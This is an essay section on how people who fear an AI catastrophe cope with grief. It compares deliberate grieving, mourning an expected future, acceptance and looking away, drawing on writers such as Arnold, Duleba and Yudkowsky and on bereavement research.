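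The three threats also differ in timing. Icelanders expect to lose the rest of their glaciers over the next 200 years, which leaves time to adapt and to develop rituals. Nuclear war could have come at any time, but the danger didn't obviously grow with each quiet year. Many people who fear AI expect the danger to grow with each new model and to reach a crisis within years. They have less time than climate scientists to get used to the idea, and less reason than teenagers had in the 1980s to feel safer as time passes.

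Finally, climate change mostly threatens partial losses. One climate scientist in the 2024 review described taking breaks from bad news so that she could return to fighting for "everything we can still save". Each fraction of a degree of warming avoided reduces the damage, so people can still save a great deal even if they fail to stop global warming. Extinction would leave nothing to save, though someone who expects AI to take control without killing everyone could still work to improve life under its rule.

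Nuclear war is a closer match to an AI catastrophe than climate change is, since most Americans in the 1980s didn't expect to survive a nuclear war. When researchers telephoned people to ask what they imagined, one answered, "I hope I die with everyone else." The mother in the effective altruism movement finds no comfort in that thought when it comes to her son.

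## The dispute over grieving on purpose

Ruth cries without meaning to when she marks her son's height on the door frame. Some writers on AI risk think people in her position should also grieve deliberately, by picturing the future they expect to lose and letting it hurt. Others would tell her to turn her attention away and get on with her work, or suspect that much of this deliberate grieving is a performance. These writers argue mostly from their own experience, but several of their claims are about how people in general cope with loss, and we can use grief research to help assess those.

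### Grieving as a skill

*The art of grieving well* (Valentine, 2015) describes grief as the process of getting used to a painful truth, and compares it to learning one's way around a new city. A visitor at first knows only the street outside the hotel, and learns over days of walking how the places nearby connect. A grieving person explores an absence in the same way. Valentine would picture particular scenes, such as texting someone a funny photograph, and feel each time that this would never happen again. With repetition, the pain became familiar and a little smaller.

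Valentine thinks people can resist this process but shouldn't. A man who drops something heavy on his foot may yell and hop about, which keeps him from noticing exactly what the pain is like. Valentine regards denial, anger and bargaining, the first three of Kübler-Ross's stages, as distractions of this kind. The skill is to keep paying attention to what hurts rather than to how unfair it is. Valentine learned this partly from a divorce, after spending most of a week grieving the children and holidays the couple would never have. Valentine's larger worry was that people who can't bear a painful truth will act as if it were false, and one of the examples was the danger from AI.

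Raymond Arnold, another writer on LessWrong, turned the idea into a procedure in *Deliberate Grieving* (2022). It has five steps:

1. He is annoyed, frustrated, afraid or defensive, but hasn't yet noticed that he has something to grieve.
2. He notices that he is clinging to something that no longer makes sense.
3. He tells himself, often reluctantly, that it is time to grieve.
4. He works out exactly what is missing and what the world is like without it.
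5. The loss sinks in, and he feels able to let go.

The fourth step is most of the work and can take years. During the pandemic, Arnold fell out over Covid rules with the people he was isolating with, and months later he was still waking up in tears about once a week. He realised that he wanted respected members of the community to interview everyone and decide who had been at fault. Almost nobody suitable was available, and the dispute wasn't worth that much of anyone's time. Once he saw that he would never get this kind of justice, he cried and felt lighter. His friend held a small funeral for her relationship with a once excellent doctor who had become impatient. She lit a candle, went through her good memories of the doctor, and blew it out. Arnold also practises on minor losses, such as a website design that his colleagues didn't want.

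He thinks people who hold on to something that is gone plan badly, and that this harms others who have to negotiate with them.

### Does avoiding grief do harm?

Arnold thought people could learn to grieve quickly as well as healthily. He had dealt with about three medium-sized losses in roughly a week each and expected his larger ones to take a few months, but he needed more than a year to feel close to normal. He later wrote that *Deliberate Grieving* had somewhat oversold his approach.

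Research gives little support to Valentine's claim that resisting grief is an error, since many bereaved people do well without visibly working through their loss. The bereaved parents who dwelt most on their babies' deaths did worse later. Valentine could answer that these parents were also searching for reasons, which is different from attending to the pain itself. The study didn't separate the two, so it doesn't show whether Valentine's kind of attention would have helped them.

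One reader answered Valentine with a clinical account in which avoidance usually helps bereaved people by giving them a rest from a truth too painful to absorb at once, and does harm only if they overuse it. This is close to the dual process model and to what Arnold does. After a couple of weeks of hard reflection, he is exhausted and needs a month or two of not thinking about the subject.

Arnold also recommends rituals. One December he and a few close friends sat around a fire, mostly in silence, for about an hour. His heavy melancholy, which was partly about existential risk, lifted by about a third. He held a second ritual a year later, felt mostly whole afterwards, and was still mostly fine the following winter. But he had been through several upheavals at once, including the end of an important relationship, and he might have recovered over those two years without the rituals. Nobody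 has tested such rituals on people who fear AI.

Rehearsing a loss has some theoretical support. Researchers have built a computer model that treats grief as replaying memories of what is gone, and they suggest that this replaying may help a learner obtain more reward. But a simulation can't show that people benefit from doing this on purpose.

Rehearsing a loss carries a particular danger when the loss is uncertain. Valentine's visitor learns his way around a city that exists, but Ruth's son may survive. If she pictures his death every evening, it may come to feel certain, even though she has learned nothing to change her estimate of 60%. Valentine later raised a similar concern. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice for people worried about AI, summarises a post in which Valentine says that much discussion of AI on LessWrong is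 an addictive way of avoiding pain through intense thought. By that account, someone can think about doom all day without grieving.

### Mourning a future

Most instructions for grieving concern a loss that has already happened. In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), Gretta Duleba, a relationship counselor and mother of three, describes how she mourns a future. If Ruth followed her method, she would start by recalling in detail what she had hoped for, such as her son's graduation or meeting his children. Next she would admit that this future was never hers, because it was only a prediction. She would compare it with the world she now expects, including any differences that come as a relief. Then she would let the anger, fear and sadness build and subside, drink some water, rest, and get on with her day. Duleba advises people to spend time in the grief, set it aside and return to it later.

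Admitting that the future was only a prediction makes sense whatever Ruth's P(doom) is. The comparison is harder for her, because it requires her to think about the one world she now believes in, and with a P(doom) of 60% she finds two worlds plausible. It works much better for the father who puts the chance of a good outcome at 3% or 5%.

Duleba also says that people facing a big loss either grieve or numb themselves, and that those who stay numb for too long end up sleepwalking through their lives. The widows who had little distress from the start are evidence against this. One of her readers argued that acceptance needn't involve grief, since a person can simply say that all is well and move on, though the reader thought this took intensive practice beforehand. Some people do seem able to cope this way, but the resilient widows may just have been lucky in their temperament.

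### Making room for painful feelings

The father with the 3% or 5% estimate tells people not to run away from grief, but he doesn't tell them to arrange sessions of it. He thinks people believe convenient falsehoods because the truth feels bad, so anyone who wants to see the danger clearly has to be able to feel bad. He allows himself to change a painful feeling by making his beliefs more accurate or by improving the world, but not by deceiving himself or filling his days with distractions. He still eats good meals and plays with his daughter, and finds that the feelings often recede when he stops fighting them. His approach is based partly on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people practise having painful feelings while they pursue what they value.

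He is more flexible in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, where he reviews other people's advice. He says it is good to put the feelings aside for blocks of time but bad to try to avoid them in general. He also came across the dual process model through an AI research tool and thought it had something in common with his own approach.

The evidence from caregivers only partly supports him. Dementia caregivers who relied on avoidance tended to grieve more, and those who accepted the situation tended to grieve less. But he accepts only his feelings about the situation, which he thinks is terrible and wants to change, and the caregiver studies don't isolate that kind of acceptance. The experience of the Australian climate scientists is also a problem for his view, since suppressing painful feelings helped them keep working.

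He deliberately errs on the side of looking at the danger too much, because nearly everyone else looks at it too little. He expects this to hurt him a bit and thinks it may be good for the planet. The benefit to the planet is doubtful, because his sadness doesn't make anyone else better informed, though talking to a neighbour or writing to a politician might.

### The case for looking away

In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Hutchinson (2026), the mother who fears for her son, instead thinks her duty is to help the world, not to feel its sadness. She writes that if looking at the sun would blind you, you can measure its brightness with instruments, so she tries to understand concrete forecasts and their probabilities. She finds it useful when other people remind her that she may look away from the sadness. She worries that staring too hard at the possibility of her son's death would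 break her, though she doesn't know how realistic this worry is. She grants that exploring their feelings might motivate other people more.

Research gives Hutchinson some reason for caution, though it can't settle what anyone's duty is. In the CALM trial, therapy had no measurable benefit for the cancer patients who began with the most distress about death. This gives very frightened people little reason to force themselves to confront death, though it doesn't show that doing so harms them.

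Her methods may not be enough to make people act. Most adults in the 1980s did nothing about the nuclear threat, which the father would explain by saying that they knew about it without feeling it. But *The Day After* upset some people, and few of them became activists.

*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* quotes another writer, Sarah, who describes living in two worlds. In the slow one there is always more time, and in the fast one AI will transform everything within a few years. She can bear the fast world for minutes or hours before she returns to the slow one. She calls living in the slow world a form of denial but recommends it, as long as people who work on AI risk do that work in the fast one. Her version of looking away probably fits the dual process model best, because she does return to the danger. The father objects that some questions, such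 as how to treat a friend who is planning for a future you don't expect, have to be faced in the fast world.

One of Duleba's readers wanted to leave the fast world for good, envied a spouse who had apparently never heard of these fears, and suggested that anyone who wasn't going to solve alignment consider leaving LessWrong. The nuclear surveys offer some support for this suggestion, since the people who worried often and stayed well tended to believe that they could help. Someone who doesn't believe this, and has no plans that depend on the forecast, may gain very little from following it.

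It is also not obvious that sadness should be in proportion to the danger. The writer TurnTrout, quoted by Scammell and DivineMango, asks what theorem requires people to be glum about a sad future. Greenberg made the same point to Rodriguez by asking her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. Rodriguez had been inclined to think that a great deal of fear was simply the correct response, but she said she would turn the dial far down, though not to zero.

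### Is grieving a performance?

In a discussion of Arnold's ideas, one commenter claimed that a large part of grieving is performance. The commenter said that people hesitate and make a drama of it when they have to give up one sacred value for another, and suggested that they could sometimes be ruthless instead. The example to follow was an ancient king in a fantasy novel who realises that he is trapped in a simulation and can't win, and immediately destroys himself to stop his captors from learning anything.

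The complaint is old. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the Stoic Seneca thought people should allow themselves natural grief but not get carried away by their emotions or by performing them for others. He had many close friends and was not a cold man.

The commenter was discussing hard choices rather than deaths, so the claim may not extend to a parent's grief. Wortman and Silver did find that other people's expectations affect how mourners behave. But if grief over AI were mostly for show, people would express it openly, and Hutchinson says that she and others in her community seldom talk about their feelings. Researchers could test the claim by asking people several times a day how much grief they feel and whether anyone is with them. If the grief is mostly for show, people should report less of it when they are alone.

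The best-known critic of drama is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Journalists sometimes ask him how he is coping with the end of the world. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), gives three answers:

- **He avoids the cliché.** He writes fiction, and a man driven mad by approaching doom is a character he finds too boring to become.
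- **He isn't the subject.** The story is about the planet, so dwelling on his own feelings would mean thinking about something that matters much less.
- **He decides to stay sane.** He treats his mental picture of how he will react as a plan he can change, and keeps falling apart out of it. He can get himself out of bed in a similar way, by picturing himself getting up and letting it happen. He insists that this is different from talking himself into a convenient belief about what he is likely to do.

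Yudkowsky doubts that more than a few people could copy these methods. He objects only to drama and foolish behaviour, and he distinguishes them from suffering, which he can't simply decide not to feel. In an older essay, which Scammell and DivineMango quote, he wrote "I do not flee my sadness" and called that sadness rational. He could accept Ruth's crying at the door frame without contradicting himself, as long as she didn't think that AI risk was mainly about her grief.

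He also warns that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to go insane may make that their default reaction. This is an empirical claim. Wortman and Silver's review suggests that people are wrong to assume everyone falls apart after a terrible loss, but it doesn't show that dropping the assumption protects anyone or suggest that the calm widows had decided to be calm.

Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk and found it helpful to hear that he could just stop. So the same person can find both kinds of advice useful. Another reader objected that avoiding obvious madness isn't enough, because people whose sense of purpose depended on leaving a mark on the world may not know what a sane person would do once they no longer expect the world to survive. Someone answered that staying still and dying quietly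 is better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. That answer won't help a demoralised researcher, who has been looking for a better plan and can't find one.

### When to grieve and when to fight

Arnold admits in *Deliberate Grieving* that it is often unclear when to grieve for something and when to fight for it. This uncertainty hardly mattered in the cases where his method worked. He could see that nobody would come to judge his dispute, and if he gave up too soon on a website design, he could raise it again next month. Someone who gives up too soon on preventing an AI catastrophe may make it slightly more likely, and can't reopen the question afterwards.

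His method does include a check, since during the fourth step he sometimes finds that the thing he is clinging to is real and worth keeping. In *Things I've Grieved* (2024), he adds that he looks for "Third Options" that would let him avoid the loss, and warns that rushing to let go can leave people "subtly broken". But he doesn't say what to do when the thing has a 40% chance of surviving. About two years after *Deliberate Grieving*, he still hoped to write a sequel about grieving in advance under uncertainty.

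According to appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people judge their situation, people feel sad when they judge that something they wanted is certainly lost and can't be recovered. Sadness makes them passive, which saves effort when effort is useless. People who think they can still change things are more likely to get angry and protest. If Ruth practises feeling that her son's adulthood is gone, she may therefore work less hard to protect it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *dying with whimsy* had a related worry, that speaking of doom as nearly certain is counterproductive. The reader wanted people to be at peace with the possibility of disaster and still work hard to avoid it.

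Arnold quotes a reply from Logan Strohl, who thinks people who try to "let go" may give up by accident, but people who mean to grieve don't. Strohl sees grieving as staying aware of how valuable something was while learning to live without it. This explains why grieving needn't make Ruth care less about her son, but not how she should act while he is still alive and she might be able to help.

Part of the conflict disappears once it is clear what a person is mourning. Arnold's list includes the idea that he could live in a small, cute village and ignore the existential risk threatening it. He was mourning a quiet life, not humanity, and giving up that life was a reason to work on the danger rather than to stop. Ruth can likewise mourn the years when she took her son's future for granted, which won't come back whatever happens, and keep fighting for that future.

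### Accepting a feeling and accepting an outcome

She may still want to mourn what she is trying to save. Whether she can do so without giving up depends on what she accepts. She can accept her sadness by not arguing herself out of it, and her forecast by believing the 60% and not searching every night for a reason to doubt it. Neither requires her to accept her son's death by no longer trying to prevent it.

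The father draws this line when he makes room for his feelings and keeps working in case of what he calls miracles. Greenberg draws it slightly differently. He told Rodriguez that acceptance means ceasing to rebel mentally against reality so that one can act. His example was a patient who will probably die, accepts the odds and does everything to improve them. Duleba says people should act on what they can control, and accept and grieve what they can't. She puts the large dangers mostly in the second group and gives her readers permission to work on something else. Ruth's job doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it might reduce the risk by a tiny amount.

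*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* describes one real case. When the father's wife had cancer, he did many things to help her so that, if she died, he wouldn't look back and think of something he had failed to try. Five years later she is fine. He evidently fought hard while he feared losing her, but he doesn't say whether he was also grieving.

He still tells readers who, like TurnTrout, want to go straight to the fight that they should first take time to feel what their estimates mean. Nobody has shown that people fight better if they do this first. The Dutch and German adults with more ecological grief did do more for the environment, which is weak evidence against the idea that grief makes people passive, but nobody had asked them to grieve on purpose.

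A trial could test this. Researchers might recruit 200 people who work on AI safety and have a P(doom) above 30%, and randomly assign half to follow Duleba's steps once a week for two months. The others would spend the same time writing about their week. Everyone would report their grief and P(doom) for six months, and colleagues who didn't know who was in which group would rate their work. If Arnold is right, the people who grieved should feel better and abandon hopeless projects sooner. If grieving mainly makes an uncertain loss feel settled, their P(doom) should rise without any new evidence, and their work may suffer.
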